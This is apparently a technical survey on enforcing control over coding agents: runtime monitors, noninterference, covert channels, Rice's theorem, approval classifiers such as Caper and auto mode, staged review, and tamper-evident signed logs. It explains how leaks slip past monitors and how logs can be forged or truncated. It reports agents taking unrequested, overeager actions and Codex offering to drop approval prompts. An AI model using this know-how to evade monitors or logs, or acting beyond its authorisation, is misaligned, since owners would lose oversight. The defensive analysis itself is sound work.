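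The monitor stops even a harmless run if the code reads the token and then tries to download a package. The request might contain the token in disguised form, and the monitor has no general way to detect this, so it applies the rule. A credential broker prevents many of these unnecessary stops by keeping the token outside the sandbox, so the code never reads it and the monitor stays in the Clean state.

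The copied token is a different problem because the monitor has enforced its rule, but the token may still leave later when something outside the sandbox uploads the project. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside the system, and that the rule works only if the definition of "send" includes all of them.

### Promises that something will happen

Owners also want some things to happen eventually, such as the agent deleting its temporary credentials. Such requirements are called liveness properties. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite run σ has some continuation τ for which P(στ) holds. Alpern and Schneider (1985) showed in *Defining Liveness* that every property of individual runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

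A monitor that can only halt an agent cannot enforce a promise that the agent will eventually delete the credentials. However long the agent has waited, it could still delete them in the next step, so the run never reaches a point where the promise has definitely failed. Halting the agent would only ensure that it never deleted them. In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still comply by doing nothing.

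A deadline turns such a promise into a safety property, since a violation can be detected as soon as the deadline passes. But a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program doesn't stop the clock, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, halting the program in time prevents a violation, though the person waiting still doesn't get the resource.

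### Policies that compare runs

Some policies depend on more than the actual run. Suppose two programs each read a secret that begins with 0 and then send the digit 0. One always sends 0, and the other copies the secret's first digit. The two runs are identical, but only the second program leaks anything. A monitor that observes the run cannot tell which program is running, because they differ in what they would have sent if the secret had begun with 1.

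Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the standard definition of this kind of secrecy, noninterference, in 1982. The research institute SRI, where the theory originated, explains it in terms of two parts of a system: one does not interfere with the other if none of its actions can influence the outputs that the other later observes. For a deterministic program with a secret input s and a public input x, the condition is:

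out(s, x) = out(s′, x) for all s, s′ and x

Here "out" means everything an outsider can observe. The equation relates two runs, so checking only one can't show whether it holds. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the general point that security properties are subtler than safety properties, and that outlawing certain behaviours does not capture them.

Halting can even create a leak. A program that may send either 0 or 1, whatever the secret is, reveals nothing about the secret to an observer. If a monitor removes every run in which the digit sent differs from the first digit of the secret, the remaining runs reveal that digit. Removing runs can never violate a safety property, but here it violates noninterference, so noninterference is not a safety property.

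Schneider points out that monitors presented as protection against information leaks enforce a stricter policy, which rules out leaks along with other behavior. The two-state monitor does this, so it stops some harmless runs.

Strict noninterference would also forbid much of what people use agents to do. A pull request depends on the project's files, so an owner who wanted to keep all information about those files from GitHub could not let the agent open one. In practice, the owner has to decide which information may leave and by what route.

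### The confinement problem

"Out" in that equation covers more than messages. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to somebody else's program and wants to be sure the program passes none of it on. If the program computes the wrong answer, the customer at least has evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

Lampson sorted possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels use anything the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program has to produce, such as the bill for its services, in which it could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels use effects that nobody intended to carry information. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed. Noise doesn't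 close such a channel, because a suitable code can still get data through slowly as long as the effect is not zero.

Lampson found it impractical to prevent leaks by forbidding a program to call any other program. The ban would have to cover the operating system, and even waiting for a disk or a turn on the processor can carry a signal. He proposed instead that the customer decide in advance how the program's behavior will look from outside, and that the operating system make it conform, perhaps by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. This can be inefficient, and it works only for channels that somebody has identified. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His more efficient alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

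According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so correct software can still have them. For example, a machine that shares its processor efficiently will let one program's load affect another's speed.

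If a channel carries at most C bits per second and the sandbox exists for T seconds, at most about C × T bits can leak. At one bit per second, a gigabyte of private files would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. Limiting the rate therefore protects large files well but does little for short secrets, which is another reason to keep keys out of the sandbox.

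A covert channel of this sort also needs a receiver that shares hardware with the sandbox, so giving the agent its own machine removes many such channels. For most coding agents, the legitimate channel is probably the more serious worry. A pull request can hold far more hidden data than a bill, and anyone can read it if the repository is public.

### Monitors that hold actions back

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can halt a program, suppress an action while the program carries on, and insert actions of their own. An edit automaton takes the sequence of actions that the program attempts and produces the sequence that the outside world observes. The paper requires the output always to obey the policy, and a run that already obeyed it to keep its meaning. Without the second requirement, a monitor could enforce any policy by letting nothing through.

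The ability to suppress and insert actions does not let a monitor enforce more policies if it must work in lockstep, passing on each action of an obedient run before it considers the next. Suppose a program may attempt any sequence of actions, and its run so far breaks the policy but some continuation would repair it. The monitor has to alter this run, because the program may end there. If the program then makes the repair, the monitor has interfered with a run that it should have left alone. A lockstep monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties.

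A monitor can enforce some rules that are not safety properties by delaying actions. Ligatti and colleagues describe a market in which anyone who takes apples must also pay for them, in either order. Taking apples before paying breaks the rule, but paying later repairs the violation, so the rule is not a safety property. The monitor holds back the action of taking apples until it receives the payment, then releases both together. If the payment never comes, the taking is never visible outside the monitor.

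The same method works for other policies. The monitor holds every action until the run so far satisfies the policy, and then releases what it has held. This can enforce any property of finite runs, provided that a program can decide whether a given finite run complies and that the policy allows doing nothing.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), extended the analysis to programs that may run for ever. A monitor can still enforce a policy by holding actions back if the policy permits an endless run exactly when infinitely many of the run's prefixes are acceptable, because the monitor then keeps getting chances to release what it holds. Every safety property meets this condition, and so does a rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The condition fails for a rule that a program must eventually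 close every resource it opens. A program that always opens the next resource before closing the previous one obeys this rule but always has something open, so the monitor would hold everything back for ever.

To hold an action back, a monitor must also let the program continue as if the action had happened. This is easy for file changes, since a sandbox can apply them to a private copy that the program reads as normal. It is impossible for actions that need an answer from outside. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email whose reply the program needs before it can continue. The monitor can't hold the email until the reply arrives, because no reply will come until the email is sent. In the pull-request job, a monitor can hold the pull request until the tests have passed, but it can't hold the request to download the package, because the installation needs the file.

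### The three goals as policies

Reclaiming, auditing and interrupting an agent's actions each involve several promises, and these differ in what a monitor needs to enforce them.

| Goal | Promise | What a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimable | The code never writes outside the workspace | The power to halt |
| Reclaimable | An upgrade takes effect completely or not at all | The power to hold changes back |
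| Reclaimable | Every token that the agent opens eventually gets revoked | More than an edit automaton, if sessions are endless and tokens overlap |
| Auditable | No action takes effect before the log contains it | The power to halt |
| Auditable | No secret influences what leaves the sandbox | Information about other possible runs |
| Interruptible | The code takes no step after the owner's order to stop | The power to halt |
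| Interruptible | A stopped run leaves a consistent workspace | The power to hold changes back |

According to the theory, a monitor can prevent or delay an external effect but cannot undo it. If a policy forbids sending a certain message, then by the definition of safety, nothing the agent does after sending it can make the run acceptable. An edit automaton has the same limit because it cannot alter an action after releasing it.

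Even a complete, tamper-evident log of actions can't always establish that no secret leaked, because a log normally describes only one run. The two programs that both sent 0 would leave identical logs. An auditor would also need the code, to study it or rerun it with a different secret. Examining code before it runs can take account of every possible run, which is why Schneider doesn't count it as monitoring. However, no general method can settle every such question for every program.

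Holding changes back also keeps an interrupted upgrade from leaving the system half-changed. If the sandbox keeps the changes in a private copy until the upgrade finishes, the owner can stop the agent at any point and discard the copy. The theory treats the release of held actions as a single event, but on a real machine a crash can interrupt it.

### What the theorems leave open

Schneider's proof assumes that a program may end at any moment without notice. In practice, the operating system usually reports when a process exits, and the harness can then restore a snapshot or revoke a token. The proof also assumes no restrictions on what the program can attempt. Ligatti and colleagues show that such restrictions can help a monitor that can only halt programs. If every program has been changed beforehand so that it closes its files before exiting, the monitor can safely let it open them, and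 the combination enforces a rule that halting alone could not. A sandbox and a monitor together can therefore enforce more than the monitor could by itself.

Schneider's model also assumes that a monitor can prevent any action it observes. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the model by separating actions a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe. The second kind includes the passage of time and, for an agent's owner, anything a remote service does with data it has already received.

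Limits on liveness are less severe when sessions are finite. An agent's job has an end, so "eventually" can mean "before the session closes", and edit automata can enforce any decidable property of finite runs. But the theorem does not bound the delay. In the worst case, the monitor holds every action until the end, by which time the actions may no longer make sense. The theory also allows a monitor unlimited memory, but this matters less because Schneider expects the policies people need to require only modest amounts.

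The impossibility results apply to exact enforcement, so an owner can often get useful protection from a stricter rule. The number of harmless runs that rule would stop depends on the job and can only be found by measurement. In the pull-request job, with a broker holding the token, the two-state monitor would probably stop very few harmless runs, because the code would have little reason to read a secret.

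## Why is generated code hard to audit before it runs, and what helps?

Unlike a monitor, an approver who reads the code could in principle refuse a harmful program before it runs. But in 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no method can correctly identify harmful programs in every case.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem is about what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour. Rice stated this for the results that programs compute, but the same argument covers effects such as deleting a file.

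The argument starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops when run on w. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will stop, and then does the opposite.

Now suppose that a checker D could always tell whether a program would ever delete a project's source code. Given any M and w, a programmer can write a new program Q with two steps:

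1. Simulate M on input w, without touching any real files.
2. Delete the source code.

Q reaches its second step only if M halts on w, so:

D(Q) = yes ⇔ M halts on w

D would therefore solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve it, D cannot exist.

Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question decidable in theory. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, far too many to check. A time limit helps much more. Running a program for a minute on a copy of the system shows whether it deletes the source code within its first minute from that starting state.

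The theorem also permits a checker that errs in only one direction, rejecting some safe programs but never approving an unsafe one. Suppose a checker rejects every program that contains a delete instruction or any means of starting another program. It never approves a deletion, but it also rejects Q when M runs for ever, although Q is then harmless. Any checker that approves only safe programs must reject infinitely many safe ones, because if it rejected only finitely many, its developer could list them as exceptions and have the perfect checker that the theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't determine how many of the rejected programs people want to run, so that has to be measured in tests.

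### One command, two workspaces

Rice's theorem applies even when the checker has the whole program. An approver for a coding agent often has only a shell command, and the code it runs is elsewhere.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build output and recompile a project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. A project file called the Makefile defines what `clean` does. In one workspace, it deletes only the build folder, which the next step recreates. In another, it deletes the source code and the repository's history. An approver that has only the request and the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

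A file edit is easier to judge than a shell command, because the proposed call contains the change. A shell command may run code from anywhere, including the project's dependencies. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine build command that starts a malicious dependency's script. The script reads the user's private login key and changes the command-line settings. In the pull-request job, the install command downloads code and then runs it, so the code may not be on the machine when the approver decides.

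The effects of generated code can also depend on inputs that don't exist until it runs. When an agent calls tools one at a time, it names each tool and supplies the arguments in a declared format, so a checker can compare them with a list of permitted values. Many agents now write a single program that calls several tools. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* that such programs can manipulate text, branch and evaluate new code in ways a fixed format would not allow, and that one tool's output feeds directly into the code that follows.

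Even an approver who knew every effect would have to decide whether those effects were acceptable. Resetting a database, for example, is routine during development but disastrous in production. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 716 tasks in realistic project workspaces to test how agents handle such distinctions. In some tasks, the project's files contain malicious instructions. In others, the agent can do an ordinary job carefully or recklessly, or the workspace contains a warning that the request itself is dangerous. Even the best of the 13 models tested caused harm in more than 54 per cent of tasks.

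### Human approval

Many harnesses ask the user for approval before running a command. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of these requests. Most of an agent's commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users also paid less attention as the requests mounted, a pattern known as approval fatigue. A sandbox Anthropic added later cut the requests by 84 per cent but didn't make the remaining ones easier to judge.

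Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't contain enough information for a sound decision (some reports fell into both groups). People publish the cases that upset them, so these figures don't measure how often approval fails in general, but they show that inattention is only part of the problem. A user who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever the script contains, however carefully they read the request.

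Agents also write commands that are hard to read. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex wrapped the replacement in a longer command with error handling and a check of the result, then offered to stop asking for approval of that kind of edit. Accepting would have let the same command edit any other file.

### Static analysis

Static analysis examines code without running it. An analysis tool can follow a script into the files it calls, trace the possible paths through them, and raise an alarm if a secret read on one line could reach a network request on another. When the tool cannot work out a value, such as a file name that the program assembles as it runs, it has to either treat the value as dangerous, which produces false alarms, or ignore that possibility, which means missing some harmful programs.

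Developers also use static analysis to look for security flaws in the code an agent has written. Rashidi describes SecureVibeBench, a benchmark of 105 programming tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 41 open-source projects, which uses functional tests and static and dynamic analysis to evaluate agents' code. The best combination of agent and model produced correct and secure code in only 23.8 per cent of cases. An owner therefore has good reason to check generated code even when the agent is honest and the program works.

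Wu and colleagues tested a related method in which a language model reads each command before it runs, along with the files it refers to, up to three levels deep, and predicts the effects for an approver. They built 102 dangerous tasks around small projects. In each, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the requested job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task has a safe version with the same request, command and files, except that the tool is harmless.

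Harm fell to 3.9 per cent of the dangerous tasks, but the approver also blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins. It blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program, because the model couldn't read those files. This result doesn't follow from Rice's theorem, since the programs are tiny and easy to analyse with the source code, but it shows the same trade-off in practice. An approver that blocks whatever it can't understand prevents a lot of harm but also stops a lot of useful work.

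### Approvers that read text

In auto mode, Claude Code makes many decisions automatically instead of asking the user. According to Wu and colleagues, it lets the agent read and edit files inside the project, and sends shell commands to a two-stage classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' outputs. This presumably protects it from instructions an attacker has planted in them. It also means that when the agent displays the Makefile, the classifier doesn't receive the contents.

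Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83 per cent of overeager actions before they run. These actions go beyond what the user asked for, even though the agent may have permission to take them. Auto mode is useful, especially for users who would otherwise approve everything, but an owner can't treat it as a guarantee because it misses about 17 per cent of overeager actions.

The number of overeager actions that reach the classifier depends heavily on how the user words the request. Rashidi describes a study of about 7,500 runs in which removing an explicit statement of what the agent was authorised to do raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent.

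### Proofs and types

Finding out whether a program is safe may be impossible in general, but checking a finished proof is mechanical. George Necula and Peter Lee used this difference in 1996 when they introduced proof-carrying code, in which a program's supplier also provides a proof that the program obeys the host's policy.

Their example was a packet filter, a small program that selects which network packets an operating system's kernel passes to an application. The filter runs inside the kernel, where a faulty one could damage the whole system. The kernel publishes a rule, for instance that a filter may use only the packet and its own scratch memory. The supplier attaches a proof that the filter's machine code follows the rule. The kernel checks the proof against the code and, if the proof is valid, runs the filter without further checks. If somebody has altered the code or the proof,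 either the check fails or the altered code still follows the rule.

The kernel doesn't need to trust the supplier, so a language model could in principle write both the code and the proof, and a mistaken proof would fail the check. But the host also rejects safe code without a valid proof, and few install scripts come with one. Somebody must also state the policy precisely, which is fairly easy for a rule about memory but not for "delete only what this user would want deleted".

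Type checking is a more familiar kind of automatic proof. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the type checker of the programming language Scala to vet an agent's code. A developer writes `agent[T](task)` at the point in a program where the agent should act, where T is the type of result the program needs. When the program reaches that point, the model writes Scala code for the task. The compiler checks the code as if the developer had written it there, and the code runs only if it passes. If it fails, the model receives the compiler's errors and tries again.

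In one example, the model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the whole snippet, so the balance stays at 100. In a language that detects this error only during execution, the code would have subtracted the 50 before failing.

LACUNA can also check permissions using an optional Scala feature called capture checking. Code can then read a file or use the network only if it holds a value that represents that permission, and the compiler tracks where those values can go. If the developer gives part of a program a file permission but no network permission, the agent's code there can read the file but cannot send it over the network, even if an injected instruction tells the model to do so. The compiler can enforce this because it checks which permissions the code could use, without having to predict what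 the code will do. As a result, it rejects some harmless code, as Rice's theorem leads one to expect.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with planted injections, running 949 trials with each of two models. The attacker succeeded seven times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and once with o4-mini-high. The type system doesn't stop an attacker from persuading the model to misuse a permission the task needs, so its protection depends on how narrowly the developer grants permissions.

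The safety came with some loss of ability. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, an agent using LACUNA with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0 per cent of 392 tasks, compared with 90.0 per cent for an ordinary tool-calling agent. A loss of 14 percentage points would matter to most users, though Zhao and colleagues call the result "on par". A weaker model had trouble writing valid Scala, and in one set of tasks the compiler rejected 89 per cent of its code.

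Zhao and colleagues also warn that "well-typed is not correct", meaning that code can pass every check and still do the wrong thing. The type system also can't control external programs that the pull-request job may need, such as a package manager, because they run outside Scala. Zhao and colleagues recommend a safe mode that stops generated code from launching such programs directly. A developer could supply a function that runs the project's tests, but its type would not show what the test scripts do. LACUNA therefore seems best suited to agents whose tools are all ordinary functions with known effects, and it doesn't solve the Makefile problem for agents that work through a shell.

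### When things change after the check

Suppose an approver does read the Makefile, correctly judges it harmless and approves the command. Before the command starts, a background process left over from an earlier step rewrites the Makefile, so the command uses a version the approver never read. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Rashidi describes a benchmark of 66 tasks that test agents for such flaws. Its developers reduced the flaws from 12 to 8 per cent of runs by rewriting prompts, monitoring whether the relevant state had changed, and merging separate tool calls so that less could happen between them. A separate study found the same weakness in ten open-source agents that operate a web browser, where a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

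The gap between approving code and running it can last for months. Anthropic points out that a user can inspect a locally installed tool and pin its version, but a remote tool can change at any time after the user approves it. A "don't ask again" rule for `make clean` has the same weakness, since it covers every future version of the Makefile.

An owner can shorten the gap by repeating the check just before the command runs. Tying the approval to a cryptographic fingerprint of the relevant files is stronger, because any change to them then cancels the approval. But the owner has to know in advance which files are relevant, and that is often hard to know for a shell command. The owner can also run the command in isolation first, then approve or reject the result.

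### Running the command before deciding

Wu and colleagues take this last approach in a system called Caper. For each shell command, it follows these steps:

1. Take a snapshot of the container that holds the workspace.
2. Run the command in that container with the network switched off, recording its system calls and holding back its output.
3. Reduce the recording to a short report of the command's effects.
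4. Give a language model the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, and ask it to allow or block the command.
5. If the model allows the command, keep the container as the command left it and pass the output to the agent. If the model blocks the command, restore the snapshot and tell the agent why.

An allowed command runs only once, so the approver judges the same run that the system keeps. This closes the gap between check and use for changes inside the container.

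A raw recording is typically 62.5 kilobytes, most of it routine activity such as loading software libraries. The report is usually under one kilobyte. It lists changed files (with the differences for small text files), output, reads of passwords or keys, and attempted connections, each with the files that the same process had read beforehand. In one task, a script that supposedly checked the project's dependencies read a file of credentials and then tried to contact outside servers. Neither the request nor the command showed this, but the report listed both actions, and the approver blocked the script.

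The tests used the 682 SABER tasks that need only a shell, plus the 102 dangerous tasks and their safe twins. Caper competed with six existing systems. CARE checks commands against fixed rules and sends unclear cases to a model. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models trained to spot unsafe requests or actions. The other two were auto mode and YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes for review. All the systems in this table used the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent:

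| System | Harm on SABER (per cent) | Harm on the 102 dangerous tasks (per cent) | Safe twins blocked (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 71.6 | None |
| CARE | 15.0 | 69.6 | 2.0 |
| TS-Guard | 18.8 | 94.1 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6 | 62.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0 | 67.6 | 0.0 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 35.3 | None |
| Auto mode | 14.8 | 62.7 | 3.9 |
| Caper | 6.7 | 7.8 | 1.0 |

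Qwen3Guard blocked no safe twins because it blocked nothing on those tasks. TS-Guard blocked 38.9 per cent of the commands it judged there, but stopped the harmful one in only 8.8 per cent of dangerous tasks. More harm occurred with TS-Guard than with no approval step, perhaps because it often stopped the agent from inspecting a tool before using it.

Other differences between the systems could explain part of Caper's lead, so a second test inside Claude Code is the most informative comparison. Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper and kept the agent and the approving model the same, which isolates the value of knowing a command's effects. Harm fell from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent on SABER, and from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent on the dangerous tasks. They had set auto mode to use an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so these figures don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it.

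The report also made the approver much less likely to block safe commands. Given only the conversation and the command, the approver blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins, and adding predicted effects didn't change that figure. With the effects that Caper observed, it blocked 1.0 per cent. A weaker approving model also blocked far fewer twins with the report, but it let through slightly more harm than without it (33.3 per cent, against 25.5), so better evidence evidently didn't make up for its poorer judgement.

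### How far the Caper results go

The 1.0 per cent figure is one blocked task out of 102, and the twins are simple cases whose tools do exactly what the user requested. On SABER, Caper blocked 23.7 per cent of all commands and at least one command in 78.8 per cent of tasks. SABER has no safe twins, so we can't tell how many of those blocks were necessary. The agent finished 48.6 per cent of the tasks safely with Caper and 57.4 per cent without any approver. Commands in ordinary work have many legitimate side effects, so false alarms there are probably more common than one in a hundred.

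The choice of agent also matters. Without an approver, an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, caused harm in 52.7 per cent of SABER tasks, compared with 19.7 per cent for GLM-5.3-Flash. That difference is larger than the improvement from any approver in the table.

Wu and colleagues changed SABER's scoring rules after finding that they sometimes counted harmless actions as harmful, such as writing a script without running it. The change could have favoured their own system, Caper, but Caper also had the lowest harm rate under the original rules, at 9.0 per cent against 16.0 to 23.4 per cent for the six others. Each system attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how much a system's decisions vary from run to run.

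Caper relies on the container, the snapshot mechanism and the approver. The first two can support a guarantee that a blocked command leaves no changes in the workspace. The approver is a language model, so even if it tends to block harmful commands, it isn't guaranteed to. It also reads file names and output that an attacker may control. Its instructions are to treat both as evidence and never as commands, but neither benchmark includes an attacker who tries to mislead it.

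Switching off the network keeps effects inside the container, but it would make the pull-request job's install command fail. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing approved sites such as package registries, because whatever those sites send back stays in the container and disappears if Caper restores the snapshot. But restoring the snapshot can't take back a secret sent out in a request, which leaves the container before the approver decides.

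### Reviewing staged changes

YoloFS lets the agent work first and the user review the file changes later. It keeps every change in a staging area, while the agent's programs behave as if the changes were real. After each command, the agent receives a list of changed files and can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews what remains and either commits it to the real files or discards it. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

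A user can't undo a program's access to a secret once the program has read it, so YoloFS can pause a program that tries to open a sensitive file and ask the user whether to allow it. The user judges the actual effect, which is easier than judging a shell command. In 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed user input 0.4 times per task on average with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often.

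Zhong and colleagues also gave Claude Code 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. It avoided the damage in only one task without YoloFS, but noticed and reversed it in eight with YoloFS. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job, as when a deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original. Those changes were still in the staging area, where a user could reject them. Software stood in for the user, so these tests don't show how often a person would notice the problem in a long list of changes.

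In the larger test by Wu and colleagues, the agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those 66 ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. This supports Wu and colleagues' argument that somebody other than the agent should judge the effects of its actions. But the comparison puts YoloFS at a disadvantage, because they scored the staged files before any user review and tested a version that never paused to ask about sensitive files. The two designs could also be combined, with a separate approver checking each command and a person reviewing the final result.

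### What a trial run cannot rule out

A trial run shows what a program did once, from one starting state. The program may behave differently on another date, on another machine, or with different random numbers. Malicious software may also detect that it is in a sandbox and do nothing suspicious.

Repeating a trial helps reveal harm only when the harm occurs at random. If a program does harm in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. This is 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n, so even after 300 clean trials, the program could still do harm in about one run in a hundred. If a program waits until a certain date to do harm, no number of trials before that date will reveal it.

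Caper avoids part of this problem by keeping the results of the run it examined. It doesn't run an allowed command again, so the command can't behave differently the second time. But the files the command leaves behind could still cause harm later. An attacker could also split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. Caper's approver has instructions to look for changes that set something up to run later, and if a later command in the container starts the planted code, Caper checks that command too.

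That protection ends when the files leave the container. In the pull-request job, the new package might install cleanly and pass every test, then behave differently on a production server that has network access and real customer data but runs neither Caper nor YoloFS.

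## What does a log of an agent's run prove?

If the upgraded package misbehaves on a production server a month later, the owner will want to know which version the agent installed, what the install script did and who approved the command. The answers depend on what some component recorded and whether anyone has changed the record since.

### Four places to record a run

Suppose the package's install script read the agent's GitHub token from a file during the pull-request job and sent it to an unfamiliar server. Four kinds of record could contain some trace of this. The harness can save the messages to and from the model, and it can save each tool call with its result. The kernel, or a substitute such as gVisor, can record system calls. An egress proxy can record connections.

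| Record | What it contains about the install | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model messages | The user's request, the model's stated reason for the upgrade and the output of the command | Anything the script did without printing it |
| Tool calls | The install command, its time, its exit status and any approval | The script's own file reads and connections |
| System calls | The script starting, opening the token file and contacting a network address | The reason for the install, and the data sent if the script encrypted it first |
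| Proxy traffic | The server's name, the time and the amount of data | Which program sent the data and what it had read, and usually the data itself |

No single record proves the theft. The tool-call record shows an ordinary install command that succeeded. The proxy's record shows a short connection to a server that might be a download mirror. The system-call record comes closest because it shows that the same process opened the token file and then made the connection, but an auditor still can't read what the process sent. To combine the records, an auditor also needs something they share, such as process numbers or synchronised clocks.

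An auditor can't determine purpose from low-level events either. When Git uploads the agent's changes, it also reads a token and connects to a server, so its system calls look much like the thief's. The model's messages do include a stated purpose, but the model may have had no information about what the script would do. Nian and colleagues note that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. If the model chose this package because of a line on a web page, an auditor has to infer that from the order of events.

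A log can be complete only for actions that must pass through whatever records them. The harness can't log the script's connection because that connection doesn't pass through it, and the proxy can log every connection only if the sandbox has no other route out. If actions can bypass the recorder, a missing entry may mean either that nothing happened or that something happened and wasn't recorded.

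A log's value as proof also depends on where the recorder runs. A recorder inside the sandbox could cover every process there, which a proxy can't do. Ghosh decided against one because code running beside it with full privileges could kill it or feed it false information.

### Altering and deleting entries

A complete log proves little if somebody can edit it afterwards. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it. Take a log with four entries:

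1. The harness starts the install command.
2. The sandbox connects to an unfamiliar server.
3. The tests pass.
4. The agent opens the pull request.

If e₁ to e₄ are the entries and H is the hash function, the logger stores these fingerprints with them:

h₁ = H(e₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)
h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)
h₄ = H(h₃, e₄)

Suppose a forger changes entry 2 so that it names the official package registry. A verifier recomputes H(h₁, e₂) and detects the change because the result differs from the stored h₂. If the forger replaces h₂ too, the check fails at h₃, because the logger computed h₃ from the old h₂. To hide the change, the forger has to replace every fingerprint from h₂ to the end of the log.

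Hashing needs no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can falsify the second entry and recompute the hashes to keep the chain consistent. A digital signature on each entry prevents this if the forger doesn't have the private signing key.

Signatures don't protect the end of the log, though. If somebody removes entry 4 with its fingerprint and signature, the other three still form a valid chain with valid signatures, and nothing in them shows that a fourth existed. Detecting the deletion requires an outside witness, a separate machine that regularly receives the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. Someone else should preferably control it. If the witness holds h₄ and the number four, anyone who compares these with the three-entry log can see that it is incomplete. Somebody can still delete entries added since the last report to the witness without being detected, so a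 logger that reports every minute risks losing about a minute of history.

Nian and colleagues rate log protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Their scale has no level for an outside witness, so a log could apparently reach the top level and still be missing its last entries.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the key signed an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry is true. If a proxy misidentifies a connection's destination and passes the wrong name to the signing program, the program signs the wrong name and the signature still verifies.

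### Tracekit Box

Ghosh's Tracekit Box, from October 2026, combines this kind of record with mediation. Each job runs in a small Firecracker virtual machine with no network card. It can affect the outside world only through channels that software on the host controls: commands started from the host, connections, secrets, calls to the model, and the patch containing the agent's file changes.

The host software calls a separate program, the signer, which the virtual machine cannot reach. Before a command starts, a connection opens or a changed file goes into the owner's project, the signer decides whether to allow it and signs the decision. It later signs the outcome. It also signs some events that it doesn't decide on, such as each use of a secret. For each use, it records the secret's name and destination but never its value.

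For the install command, the record would contain the exact command, its exit status and a decision for every connection the script opened. It would not list the processes the command started. If an agent ran a script containing a hundred commands, the record would contain one command decision, plus whatever those commands did at the sandbox's exits.

Tracekit Box is meant to stop working when it can't keep its record. It won't start without a signer unless the operator explicitly chooses an unrecorded run. If the signer stops responding, no new command starts and no new connection opens. If the system loses an entry it classes as essential, it stops the virtual machine and records the gap. An auditor who trusts the host software can therefore treat a connection's absence from the record as evidence that the job never made it.

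At the end of a job, the owner can export the record as a file that anyone can check offline. The check covers every signature and the job's hash chain, and confirms that the job's first and last entries belong to a Merkle tree. The tree hashes entries in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one fingerprint covers them all. Proving that an entry belongs to a large log therefore requires few other fingerprints, at most 13 for the 5,978 entries in Ghosh's demonstration. The demonstration job accounted for 102 of those entries, including decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections.

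How much the exported file proves depends on who could have reached the signing key. In every case that Ghosh reports, the signer ran under the same user account as the rest of the host software, with no outside witness. The agent couldn't have forged an entry, but any program running under that account could have. Running the signer under a separate account would limit forgery to whoever controlled that account or administered the machine. The record's completeness also depends on the job having run in a virtual machine with no other exits, which the file can't prove.

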